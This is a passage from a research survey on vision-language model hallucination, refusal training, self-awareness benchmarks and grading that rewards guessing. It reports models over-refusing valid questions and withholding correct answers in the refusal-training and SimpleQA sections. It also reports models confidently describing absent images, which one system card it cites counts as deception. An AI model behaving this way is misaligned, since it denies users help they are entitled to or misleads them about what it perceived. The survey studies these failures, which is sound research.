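Here $Q_\emptyset$ is an empty prompt such as "What is the answer?". A positive value means the question's text makes the correct answer more probable even without an image. For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, which means the text made the correct answer about 3.3 times as probable if the logarithm is natural. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, so the text made the correct answer less probable. Yet VQA-RAD questions produced many mirages, and a language model labelled 98% of those questions as impossible for a person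 to answer without the image. Ben-Levi and colleagues conclude that the model must be inventing visual content there, because the text helps so little.

This explanation is plausible, but others are possible. VQA-RAD has yes-or-no and free-form questions, while the other two benchmarks are multiple choice, and the format could affect how easily a probe separates the answers. A model can also answer from a bad textual guess, which would produce a mirage and a low PHI without an invented image. The researchers trained separate probes on questions that seem to need an image and questions that don't. This should have raised accuracy if two mechanisms were mixed together, but accuracy stayed around 60%. They present the two causes as a hypothesis and propose testing it by altering the activations directly.

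If they are right, removing giveaway questions from the training text would reduce only some mirages. Reducing the rest would require changing how the model represents visual content.

### What training leaves out, and what it can add

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to the loss used in instruction tuning. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average losses is

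$$\beta = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

$H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given only the question $Q$, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is the uncertainty given both the question and the image $V$. The difference, $I$, is the information that the image adds. Suppose the wording of each yes-or-no question in a set lets a reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, and the image settles the rest. Ignoring the image then adds 0.33 nats of loss per question, compared with 0.69 if the wording gave no clue. The easier it is to predict answers from the questions alone, the less a model can reduce its training loss by using the image.

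The reward rarely falls to zero, so this does not show that models ignore images in general. A simpler and broader explanation from Ahmed and colleagues is that ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or unrelated image, so the loss does not determine how the model should respond to them. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on valid examples alone, its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%.

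They then added the missing cases. They paired each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image of a different kind, and trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. Together with an earlier stage that trained the connector to match questions with images, this reduced the mirage rate in all ten models they tested, from 45–88% to 3–18%. A check against human labels suggests that their automatic judge overstates these rates.

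Training the model to refuse was not enough by itself. When the researchers kept the correct images and taught the model to decline unanswerable questions about them, the mirage rate remained at 77%. When the only examples to decline had blank images, the model learned to refuse those but still answered 92% of questions about wrong images as if the images were the right ones. Wrong images of the same kind remained the hardest even after the full training. Averaged over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the mirage rate fell almost to zero on blank images but only from 38% to 24% on these.

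The same training made the model refuse more often when the image was valid. The refusal rate rose from 3% to an average of 15%, ranging from 4% to 25% across runs that differed only in random seed. The runs with the fewest mirages refused most often on valid images. Some of these refusals may have been justified, because the original model answered only 47% of the questions with valid images correctly, and accuracy after training was about the same. A separate image-matching model, which blocked answers when the picture did not seem to fit the question, stopped as many mirages as the training did on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but preserved fewer correct answers (38% compared with 45%).

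OpenAI has also trained a model on requests with missing images. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company removed important content from users' requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with the images removed. *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) reports that o3, an earlier model, gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

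The system card counts such answers as deception, which it defines as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions. The label fits a model that detects that the chart is missing and describes it anyway, but the rate of confident answers cannot show whether the model detected this. OpenAI also evaluated a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, for the deceptive behaviors discussed in the GPT-5 card.

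GPT-5's 9% is far below the rate of more than 60% that Asadi and colleagues report for a group of models that includes GPT-5. The two tests used different questions and graders. OpenAI also tested the version that reasons before answering, while Asadi and colleagues ran some GPT models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5 may also have learned to recognise missing images mainly in requests like those it was trained on.

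Ahmed and colleagues' training did carry over to blurred images, although it had included no examples of declining because of blur. As they progressively blurred the correct images, the fully trained model's refusal rate rose from 29% to 63%. They did not report whether the extra refusals were on questions the model would have answered wrongly because of the blur.

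## Measuring whether a model knows what it cannot see

A model that refuses more questions as a photograph gets blurrier may be detecting that its answers are becoming unreliable, or it may just have become more likely to refuse in general. MM-SAP and QL-Bench, two benchmarks from 2024, help distinguish these explanations by repeating each refused question without the option to refuse.

### Known and unknown unknowns

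Wang and colleagues based MM-SAP on the knowledge quadrant, a two-by-two scheme that other researchers had already applied to text-only language models. It sorts questions by whether a model has the information needed to answer them and whether the model recognises this. A question is a "known known" if the model can answer it and does, and a "known unknown" if the model lacks the information and refuses. An "unknown known" is a question that the model refuses although it could have answered it. An "unknown unknown" is one that it answers without having the information, which is how hallucinations arise. For vision-language models, the information can come from the image or from what the model has learned about how things such as brands and landmarks look.

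Every MM-SAP question has five options, one of which is a refusal. A model earns a point on basic visual questions only for the right answer, and on questions that go beyond the image only for a refusal. On questions that need outside visual knowledge, either can earn the point, but a refusal counts only if the model picks a wrong option when the refusal option is removed. The overall score is the percentage of the 1,150 questions that earn a point.

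Qwen-VL-Max scored highest, with 75.4, and GPT-4V came second with 71.9. The knowledge questions are the only group in which the right time to refuse depends on the model. GPT-4V gave justified refusals on 12.1% of these questions, compared with 3.8% for Qwen-VL-Max. About a quarter of GPT-4V's refusals in this group were over-refusals, compared with 42% for InfMLLM-7B, an open model.

Wang and colleagues also told models to decline when they did not know the answer. With this instruction, GPT-4V's right answers on the knowledge questions fell by 4.4 percentage points and its justified refusals rose by 4.8, so the two changes almost cancelled out in the score. The extra refusals seem to have been split about equally between questions it would have got right and questions it would have got wrong. That is better than refusing at random, because GPT-4V had been right on 76% of the knowledge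 questions it chose to answer. Most of the benefit came from questions that no model could answer from the image, where GPT-4V's refusals rose from 77% to 87%.

### How QL-Bench works

Sun and colleagues applied the same method to low-level perception. Their test set, LLSAVisionQA, has 2,990 single images and 1,999 pairs of images, with one question for each. It matches Q-Bench+, the earlier test by Zhang and colleagues, in size, image sources and question types, and mainly adds an "I don't know" option. About two thirds of the single images are ordinary photographs, and the rest are computer-generated or artificially distorted.

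The single images come with 1,098 yes-or-no questions (such as "Is this image clear?"), 913 "what" questions (such as which distortion an image has) and 979 "how" questions, which ask for a degree, such as high, medium or low clarity. Each question has one to three wrong options. In Q-Bench+, guessing is right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions, about 28% on "what" questions and 33% on "how" questions.

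Sun and colleagues introduced three scores and two further measures in 2024, and replaced one of the measures in 2025. Suppose a model faces $N$ questions, answers $C$ of them correctly and refuses $R$. Of those refusals, $J$ are justified, meaning that the model picks a wrong answer when the refusal option is gone. The five measures in their 2025 paper are then:

- $\text{score}_{cc} = 100\,C/N$, the percentage of all questions that the model answers correctly.
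- $\text{score}_{rc} = 100\,J/N$, the percentage that it refuses with justification.
- $\text{score}_{sa} = \text{score}_{cc} + \text{score}_{rc}$, the overall self-awareness score.
- Answer accuracy $= 100\,C/(N-R)$, the percentage correct among the questions it chooses to answer.
- Self-awareness rate, or SA rate $= 100\,R/(N-C)$, the number of refusals as a percentage of all questions that it does not answer correctly.

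Without the second run, a model could raise its score by refusing questions it was able to answer. With it, over-refusals earn nothing.

GPT-4o's yes-or-no results show how the measures work. It answered 764 of the 1,098 questions correctly (69.58%) and refused 41 (3.73%). Without the refusal option, it got 25 of those 41 right and 16 wrong. Only those 16 refusals count as justified (1.46% of all questions), so its self-awareness score is 69.58 + 1.46 = 71.04. Its answer accuracy is higher (72.3%) because that measure leaves out the 41 refusals.

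The SA rate counts all refusals, including those of questions the model would have answered correctly, although Sun and colleagues describe it as the probability that a model rejects questions it would answer incorrectly. A model that refused everything would therefore have an SA rate of 100%. GPT-4o's rate is 41 out of 334, or 12.3%, but those 41 refusals include the 25 questions it got right when it had to answer. It refused 16 of the 309 questions it would have got wrong, or 5.2%.

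The 2024 paper instead used an "answer rate", defined as the percentage of questions a model does not refuse. But the published values equal 100 minus $\text{score}_{rc}$, so they don't count over-refusals as refusals. GPT-4o's answer rate on yes-or-no questions is listed as 98.5%, although the model answered only 96.3% of them. The counts in this section use the true number of refusals, calculated from the 2025 paper's figures for single images.

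### What the 2024 models did

The fifteen models Sun and colleagues tested are now well behind the best, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. On single images, InternLM-XComposer2d5, an open model, had the highest self-awareness score, 70.9. GPT-4o scored 69.3, GPT-4V 67.5 and Gemini-1.5-Pro 59.6. These scores come almost entirely from right answers. No model justifiably refused to answer more than 7.1% of the questions, and nine justifiably refused less than 2%. Sun and colleagues later trained their own model, SAFEQA, which scored 88.1.

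For comparison, Zhang and colleagues report that people they class as senior-level answered 82% of the Q-Bench+ test questions correctly, and junior-level people 74%. On "how" questions, the figures were 72% and 60%. Some of a model's forced answers that are marked wrong may therefore be opinions that many people share, and a refusal can count as justified because the model's forced answer differed from the answer key.

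Three of the models refused often enough for their refusals to be informative.

| Model | Question type | Refused | Right when forced to answer | Right when it chose to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes-or-no | 41 | 61% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | What | 46 | 37% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | How | 57 | 54% | 63% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | Yes-or-no | 98 | 47% | 64% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | What | 78 | 19% | 61% |
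| Gemini-1.5-Pro | How | 72 | 31% | 52% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | Yes-or-no | 0 | – | 53% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | What | 145 | 34% | 67% |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | How | 169 | 31% | 55% |

In every row with refusals, the model did worse on the questions it had refused than on those it had chosen to answer, so its refusals were not random. Gemini-1.5-Pro is the clearest case. When forced to answer the questions it had refused, it did no better than guessing on any type of question, so it seems to have refused mostly when it did not know the answer.

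But the models did not refuse most of the questions they would have got wrong. GPT-4o refused 7.7% of these questions and 3.5% of those it would have got right. For Gemini-1.5-Pro, the figures were 12.8% and 4.9%. InternLM-XComposer2d5 had the highest share of justified refusals among the models discussed here, 34 out of 39, but it still answered 864 questions incorrectly.

Sun and colleagues also divided the single-image questions by whether they concern distortions or other attributes, and whether they concern the whole picture or part of it. All fifteen models were most accurate on attributes other than distortion in part of a picture, such as the colour of one object. GPT-4o refused 9% of the questions about distortion in part of a picture, such as whether a flower is in focus, but only 3% of those about distortion of the whole. Gemini-1.5-Pro followed the same pattern, refusing 16% and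 5%. One possible reason is that the model also has to locate the flower, which adds a second source of uncertainty. InternLM-XComposer2, however, refused more of the questions about the whole picture (16%) than about part of it (12%). The groups may also differ in their mix of yes-or-no, "what" and "how" questions, so the effect of the distortion itself is uncertain.

On pairs of images, Gemini-1.5-Pro overtook GPT-4o in self-awareness, scoring 68.9 to GPT-4o's 65.3, although it answered only 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o. Its lead came from justified refusals, which it gave to 20.8% of the questions, while GPT-4o gave them to 2.5%.

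The 2025 paper does not cover pairs and the 2024 answer rates omit over-refusals, so it is unknown how often Gemini-1.5-Pro over-refused on pairs. The remaining 31% of its responses could be wrong answers, over-refusals or a mix of both. GPT-4V's result is hard to interpret for the same reason. It correctly answered 78% of the pair questions in the Q-Bench+ test set, where it had no option to refuse, but only 59% of those in QL-Bench. Over-refusals may explain part of the drop, but so may changes to the model or the marking.

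Sun and colleagues conclude that most models showed stronger self-awareness on image pairs than on single images, but their figures offer little support for this. Of the six models they tested on both, only Gemini-1.5-Pro had a share of justified refusals more than one percentage point higher on pairs, and for two models the share was slightly lower.

### When refusing pays

Suppose a model's answer to a question has probability $p$ of being right. If it answers, it can expect to earn $p$ points towards its self-awareness score. If it refuses, it earns a point only when its forced answer would have been wrong, so it can expect $1-p$. Refusing therefore pays only if

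$$1 - p > p, \quad \text{that is, if } p < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A model that correctly estimates a 60% chance that its answer is right should give that answer, even if the user would much prefer "I don't know" to a 40% chance of being misled. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a model that uses its information well can never expect to gain by refusing.

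If the model had answered every question in a set, it would have gained a point for each over-refusal and lost one for each justified refusal. Refusing therefore raises its score above its forced accuracy only if more than half of its refusals are justified. GPT-4o's 41 refusals on yes-or-no questions left it 9 points worse off (25 over-refusals minus 16 justified ones). Over all the single images, it made 71 justified refusals and 73 over-refusals, so refusing barely changed its score. But the score doesn't reflect GPT-4o's ability to pick out harder questions. It was right on 70% of the questions it answered and would have been right on 51% of those it refused.

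Lucky guesses make the problem worse. A model that guesses at random among $k$ options will be right $1/k$ of the time, and each correct guess makes a sensible refusal count as an over-refusal. This happens to a quarter of such refusals when there are four options and half when there are two. GPT-4o's 25 right answers out of 41 are within the range expected from tossing a coin. They also match what it would have scored by always saying "yes", because Zhang and colleagues made "no" the right answer to only about 40% of the yes-or-no questions. The result is therefore not good evidence that GPT-4o knew the answers to the questions it "over-refused". Researchers could reduce the effect of luck by asking each forced question several times, with the options reordered or the question reworded, and counting an over-refusal only when the model is consistently right.

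A very weak model can raise its score by refusing every question. If its accuracy when forced to answer is below 50%, refusing them all gives it a score above 50. The open model mPLUG-Owl would have raised its QL-Bench score from 47.7 to about 53 by doing so. MM-SAP has the same weakness, made worse by the 400 questions on which refusal is the only right response. LLaVA-7B scored 44.5 on MM-SAP and would have scored about 51 if it had refused all 1,150 questions. A self-awareness score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's accuracy and its numbers of justified refusals and over-refusals.

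### Are models less self-aware on simple questions?

Sun and colleagues report that models are less self-aware on simple questions (mainly yes-or-no ones) than on complex ones. The scoring of refusals could produce such a result by itself. If a model refused equally often on every type of question, and only when it could only guess, half of its yes-or-no refusals would earn credit, compared with about 70% of its other refusals.

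The scoring accounts for the whole difference for Gemini-1.5-Pro. It gave justified refusals to 4.7% of yes-or-no questions, 6.9% of "what" questions and 5.1% of "how" questions. Overall, it refused 8.9%, 8.5% and 7.4% of them, so if anything it refused yes-or-no questions most often. The scoring explains only part of the difference for GPT-4o, which also refused fewer yes-or-no questions overall (3.7%) than "what" (5.0%) or "how" questions (5.8%).

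The scoring explains very little of the other thirteen models' low scores, because they hardly ever refused yes-or-no questions. Seven never did, and the thirteen together refused only 23 times in 14,274 responses. Even if every refusal had counted as justified, their scores would still have been close to zero. InternLM-XComposer2, for example, refused about one in six of the "what" and "how" questions but none of the 1,098 yes-or-no questions, although it got 47% of them wrong.

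The finding therefore describes how most of these models behave, but it does not show that they are worse at recognising their errors on simple questions. A yes-or-no question may prompt one of those two answers so strongly that the model does not choose a third option, however uncertain it is. Training may also play a part, since refusals are rare in instruction data. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by asking about the same defect in the same picture in two formats, for example "Is this image blurred?" and "What is wrong with this image?".

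The yes-or-no questions are also probably not simpler than the others. GPT-4o answered about 70% of them correctly, compared with 71% of the "what" questions, but a random guess is far more likely to be right when there are only two options. Assuming GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew the answer to about 39% of the yes-or-no questions, 60% of the "what" questions and 40% of the "how" questions. On this estimate, refusing was as justified for yes-or-no questions as for the others.

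### Newer models

*Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) introduces a related test, HumbleBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images in which "None of the above" is always an option and sometimes the right one. It covers 27 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B. Even the strongest model chose "None of the above" in only about half of the cases where that was the correct answer. Several large proprietary models were no better at this than the best open model.

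A prompt urging caution made the models choose "None of the above" more often but did not make them better at detecting when that answer was correct. This was a less favourable result than GPT-4V's on the MM-SAP knowledge questions. When the researchers replaced the images with noise, models still picked a specific answer to nearly half of the questions. Similarly, Suhas and colleagues found that three of four recent open models never refused when the photographs were missing.

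Choosing "None of the above", however, asserts that every other option is false, which is different from saying "I don't know". To be right, a model has to see the picture well enough to rule the other options out. A model that cannot tell whether a photograph is blurred or noisy has no basis for answering "neither". HumbleBench is therefore a good test of whether newer models will reject a false premise, but weaker evidence about whether they can tell when their own perception has failed.

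### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give no credit for refusing to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and none for a blank, so a student who is unsure should guess. They imagine two models that are identical except that one admits when it is uncertain and the other always guesses. The model that guesses will score higher on accuracy, although the other is more trustworthy. If developers select and tune models by such scores, they will end up with models that guess.

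Suppose every refusal scores zero and at least one possible answer scores one. However unsure the model is, some answer has a probability $p > 0$ of being right, and so an expected score above zero, which means that refusing never gives the highest expected score. The argument applies to the original Q-Bench+ as well as to text questions, since a model that replies "I can't tell" when asked about blur gets no point there.

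Kalai and colleagues support the claim in a second paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% and wrong on 20.8%, and it declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, even though it made more than three times as many errors.

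They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and decline to answer when the penalty is high. When GPT-5-mini was told that only correct answers would count, it stopped declining to answer and scored 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, so it had evidently been withholding some correct answers.

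Kalai and colleagues then tested a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and declined if its two answers disagreed. This lowered accuracy for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. When scoring deducted one point per error, the method raised all four scores, whether or not the question stated the penalty. So a penalty alone makes the method worthwhile, and stating it matters mainly because the model can adjust. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, the researchers changed the procedure so that the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining, and accuracy appeared to rise.

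QL-Bench already grades models on more than accuracy, and its self-awareness score creates the same incentive as deducting one point for each wrong answer. Under either rule, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than rewarding every guess, but not suitable for every use.

GPT-4o's refusals on yes-or-no questions improve its score only if the penalty for an error is more than about 1.6 points. It refused 41 of these questions, and would have got 25 right and 16 wrong had it answered. Refusing them therefore lowered its score by 9 points with a one-point penalty, but would have raised it by 23 with a three-point penalty. Even then, GPT-4o would have scored −115 on the yes-or-no questions, so it would have done better to refuse them all. Nobody had told it about any penalty, so this score reflects how unreliable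 its answers were for a cautious user, and is little evidence of whether it could have adjusted to one.

The incentive argument is convincing as a criticism of benchmarks, but the evidence that grading causes models to guess is indirect. The experiments show that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a method that reduces errors, not that developers have rejected such methods for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA. The questions also tested knowledge of facts rather than the ability to see.

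## Instruction data built from a model's own errors

Because instruction data contained few "no" answers, many early open models answered "yes" to almost anything. The usual test for this is POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a photograph. Half of the objects are present. The absent ones are random, common in the whole image collection, or "adversarial", meaning that they often appear alongside the things in the picture. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, report that LLaVA-13B was right 50% of the time on all three kinds. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.66, close to the 0.67 that a model would get by always answering "yes".

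### A remedy for all models

To counter this tendency, Liu, Lin and colleagues built LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 examples written by GPT-4. As with LLaVA's data, GPT-4 received only text: captions and coordinates for about 21 regions of each image. Some of the questions contain a false premise, in that they mention an absent object, give a real object the wrong attribute (such as the wrong colour of clothing), or alter a fact from the caption. The target answer corrects the mistake. Ten annotators checked 500 examples and judged 85% of the answers acceptable.

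Fine-tuning mPLUG-Owl on this data raised its POPE accuracy from 52% to 86% when the absent objects it was asked about were chosen at random. Accuracy rose only from 60% to 65% in the adversarial setting, where the absent objects are ones likely to appear in such a scene.

The mix of training examples strongly affects accuracy. A model trained only on ordinary questions, meaning those without false premises, correctly answered fewer than 10% of false-premise questions. A model trained only on false-premise questions correctly answered 10% of ordinary questions, compared with 92% for a model trained on equal numbers of both. Unbalanced data can therefore replace a bias toward answering "yes" with a bias toward answering "no".

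Another general approach is to stop the text-only model from inventing things when it writes the training data. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation*, told GPT models to ask only about what human-written captions state. When asked to list the objects in a picture, a model trained on this data named an absent object in 9% of answers, compared with 76% for the same model trained on LLaVA's data. Part of the difference may come from answer length, since target answers average 5 words in the new dataset and 61 in LLaVA's. But the model trained on the new data also named a larger share of the objects actually in the picture, 32% compared with 21%.

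Neither dataset takes account of which errors a particular model makes.

### Do models hallucinate different things?

Hu, Tu and Sang (2024), in *Prescribing the Right Remedy*, argue that a general dataset will miss many of a model's errors because each model makes different ones. They had MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl describe 2,000 photographs from COCO and counted the objects each model mentioned that were not in the photographs. MiniGPT-4 most often added clouds and sky, while mPLUG-Owl most often added people and cars. The two models shared nine (45%) of their 20 most common false objects.

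This percentage ignores the order of the lists, so Hu and colleagues also calculated rank-biased overlap (RBO), which is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. Some versions give extra weight to the top of the lists. The published values match the simplest version, which compares the first $d$ entries of each list, $A_d$ and $B_d$, and averages over every depth up to $k$:

$$\text{RBO}_k = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{d=1}^{k} \frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

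The top-five lists, for example, shared one object. Their RBO of 0.09 is the value they would have if that object was in both top fours but not in both top threes, because the overlaps at depths one to five would then be 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.09. The RBO for the top 20 was 0.212, so the shared objects mostly ranked low in at least one list.

A low value is hard to interpret without a baseline, and Hu and colleagues did not compare a model with itself on two different sets of photographs. Chance also affects the order of the rarer objects. They do not describe merging synonyms, so "people" on one list may not have matched "man" on another. On photographs of kitchens alone, the value rose to 0.348, perhaps because any model would list similar objects for a kitchen.

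They make the same comparison with the absent objects that GPT-4 invented for LRV-Instruction. The RBO was 0.106 for mPLUG-Owl and 0.307 for MiniGPT-4. MiniGPT-4's errors were thus more similar to the objects GPT-4 invented than to mPLUG-Owl's errors, although the comparisons used different photographs. A general dataset may therefore happen to suit some models quite well.

### From a false description to a training question

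Hu and colleagues call their method DFTG, short for "Diagnose First, Then Generate". One of their photographs shows an aeroplane parked on a runway. It goes through the following steps:

1. mPLUG-Owl describes the picture in detail, and its description includes a person and a truck that are not there.
2. GPT-3.5 extracts each object from the description, with its attribute and number, such as "airplane, white, one".
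3. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, searches the photograph for each object. Such a detector accepts any object described in words, while older ones recognise only a fixed list.
4. The method compares the two results. If the description mentions a truck and the detector finds none, the truck counts as a hallucination. If the detector finds an aeroplane but no "red airplane", then "red" counts as one.
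5. Templates turn the results into questions and answers. The truck gives "Is there a truck in the image?" with the answer "No, there is no truck in the image."

MiniGPT-4 described a cloud that was not in the same photograph, so its training data would contain a question about a cloud instead. The templates cover the existence, attributes and positions of objects and the relations between them. Only the questions about existence and attributes are fully targeted at the model's own errors, because the method cannot diagnose errors about relations. It generates the questions about relations from the detector's coordinates.

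The 2,000 photographs produced 79,000 examples for MiniGPT-4 and 58,000 for mPLUG-Owl. Hu and colleagues then fine-tuned only the connector in MiniGPT-4 and a small set of added parameters in mPLUG-Owl's language model.

### Higher scores and other explanations for them

Hu and colleagues compared their data with LRV-Instruction and with VIGC, another general dataset. Besides POPE, they used AMBER, which has questions about absent objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations, and VHTest, which contains generated images in eight categories. The table shows average accuracy.

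| Fine-tuning data | MiniGPT-4, POPE | MiniGPT-4, AMBER | MiniGPT-4, VHTest | mPLUG-Owl, POPE | mPLUG-Owl, VHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 49.8% | 43.9% | 58.4% | 46.8% |
| LRV-Instruction | 69.7% | 58.3% | 42.7% | 65.3% | 45.6% |
| VIGC | 71.5% | 51.9% | 51.9% | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| Targeted (DFTG) | 75.8% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 67.0% | 51.2% |

The targeted data scored highest in every column, but its lead over the best general dataset on POPE was only 4.3 points for MiniGPT-4 and 1.7 for mPLUG-Owl. When Liu, Lin and colleagues replaced part of mPLUG-Owl's original fine-tuning data with LRV-Instruction, the model averaged about 75% on POPE, well above both corresponding figures here. The two groups also report very different F1 scores for the original mPLUG-Owl (0.64 to 0.68, compared with 0.29 to 0.48), so they probably asked the questions or counted the answers differently.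 The 1.7-point lead is small compared with these differences.

The targeted questions also resemble those in the test. POPE uses COCO photographs and asks "Is there a … in the image?", the same wording as the DFTG template for existence, whereas LRV-Instruction deliberately varies its wording. Some of the gain may therefore come from practice with the format.

On AMBER, the largest gain was on questions about whether an object exists, where MiniGPT-4's score rose from 57% to 89% and mPLUG-Owl's from 22% to 77%. The published F1 scores imply that the right answer to all of these questions is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. When Hu and colleagues trained MiniGPT-4 only on existence questions, its F1 score on AMBER's attribute questions rose from 48.4 to 63.1, nearly as much as with all four types of question (64.2), which also suggests a general shift in how the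 model answers.

Performance fell in some VHTest categories. MiniGPT-4 dropped from 47% to 40% on orientation, and mPLUG-Owl dropped from 50% to 45% on orientation and from 45% to 33% on counting. The DFTG templates cover neither skill, but scores rose in some other categories they leave out, such as reading text. Each category seems to have only 150 questions, so the smaller losses may be due to chance, but the drop in counting is less likely to be.

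Hu and colleagues controlled for quantity and image source in one experiment. They took 2,000 examples from LRV-Instruction and generated 2,000 targeted ones from the same images, with each set half positive and half negative. MiniGPT-4 did better on both POPE and AMBER when trained on the targeted set. This is their best evidence for targeting, but the two sets also differed in wording, not only in the choice of absent objects. Training MiniGPT-4 on DFTG questions about mPLUG-Owl's errors could isolate the effect of the choice of objects. If those questions worked equally well, the improvement would be due to the templates.

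### Errors that several models share

The case for targeting also depends on how often one model's errors mislead another. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, measured this by searching ReLAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, for pictures in which a model reports an absent object. In one version of the search, a language model suggests scenes that might be misleading. In the other, the method adjusts the input $C$ of an image generator until the generated picture $q(C)$ makes this sum as small as possible:

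$$-\log p_{\text{vlm}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid q(C)) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid q(C))\big)$$

The first term is small when the vision-language model reports that the object is present, and the second is small when an object detector does not detect it. The method then retrieves real images similar to the generated one, keeps those that still mislead the model, and searches for more images similar to each of them. This produces groups of similar images, which show that an error is systematic.

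The search found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups, covering 380 kinds of object and three models. Some of the associations are easy to understand, such as reporting a cello in pictures of sheet music. Others are harder to understand, such as PaliGemma reporting leopards in pictures of beads, or a version of LLaVA-NeXT reporting a dam in pictures of bare feet. A general dataset is unlikely to include such cases. When people checked a sample of the images for PaliGemma, 5% did contain the object and 8% were ambiguous.

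Augustin and colleagues then showed the images to other models. The table gives the share of images that misled each model, counting only those from the search with generated pictures. The two LLaVA-NeXT models differ only in their language model, Vicuna or Mistral.

| Images that misled | PaliGemma | LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | Qwen2-VL-72B | Llama 3.2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
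| PaliGemma | – | 43% | 23% | 15% | 10% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna) | 30% | – | 33% | 13% | 9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Mistral) | 35% | 66% | – | 21% | 15% |

The average transfer rate across the models tested ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a model with a CLIP encoder. A model with the same language model but a SigLIP encoder averaged 43%, so both the encoder and the language model affect which errors carry over. Images from the search with generated pictures usually transferred slightly less than those from the language model's suggestions, as expected if optimising against one model finds errors specific to that model.

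Two thirds of the images that misled the Mistral version also misled the Vicuna version, but only one third of those that misled the Vicuna version also misled the Mistral version. The Vicuna version answers "yes" more often in general, including when the object is present. Its errors might therefore make good training data for both. Many of the examples would be redundant for the Mistral version, but they would probably do it little harm.

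Transfer thus weakens the claim that every model needs its own dataset, at least among closely related models. The case for targeting remains stronger for newer models. At least 79% of the images in the table that misled older models did not mislead Qwen2-VL-72B or Llama 3.2-VL, so training the newer models on those images would mostly waste effort. Augustin and colleagues did not mine the newer models, so it is unknown how many of their errors the older ones share. Developers could also share the resource-intensive part of the work by pooling difficult images from many models, then keeping those that mislead the model they want to train.

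Augustin and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on images where it had wrongly reported an object, along with twice as many images that did contain the objects. Accuracy on DASH-B, their new benchmark, rose from 56.4% to 68.0%. It fell slightly on POPE, from 87.2% to 86.4%, and on general questions about images. DASH-B consists of images that also caused errors in both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2-VL, plus images that contain the objects. The gain therefore shows that training on a model's own errors can correct errors that other models share, though it gives no evidence that this works better than training on another model's errors.

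Models may also differ in whether a repair aimed at one type of error helps with others. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies internal pathways that contribute to false reports of objects and intervenes on them. In three models, including Qwen3-VL, the same intervention reduced errors about relations by 36 to 47%. InternVL3-14B improved a lot on POPE but little on AMBER.

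### Does it help to select the errors?

Diagnosing a model's errors from its descriptions has become less useful as models have improved. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares ten years of captioning models and finds very few hallucinated objects in the captions of recent ones, so DFTG would have few errors to work from. Direct questions still expose many errors. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) used such questions to train Qwen3-VL-8B on its own failures.

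Researchers generated 2.5 million pairs of yes-or-no questions about photographs. The two questions in a pair differ in one detail and have opposite answers. For example, a pair might be "Is the car above the skateboard?" and "Is the car below the skateboard?" The model got at least one answer wrong in 22% of all pairs and in 54% of those about spatial relations.

One of the researchers checked 100 of these failures by hand and found that 45 were clear model errors, 37 had wrong labels and 18 were ambiguous. Selecting failures concentrates wrong labels, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the label is wrong. If 4% of labels are wrong and a model independently errs on 6% of questions, about 40% of its apparent failures will have wrong labels. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, that share rises to 67%.

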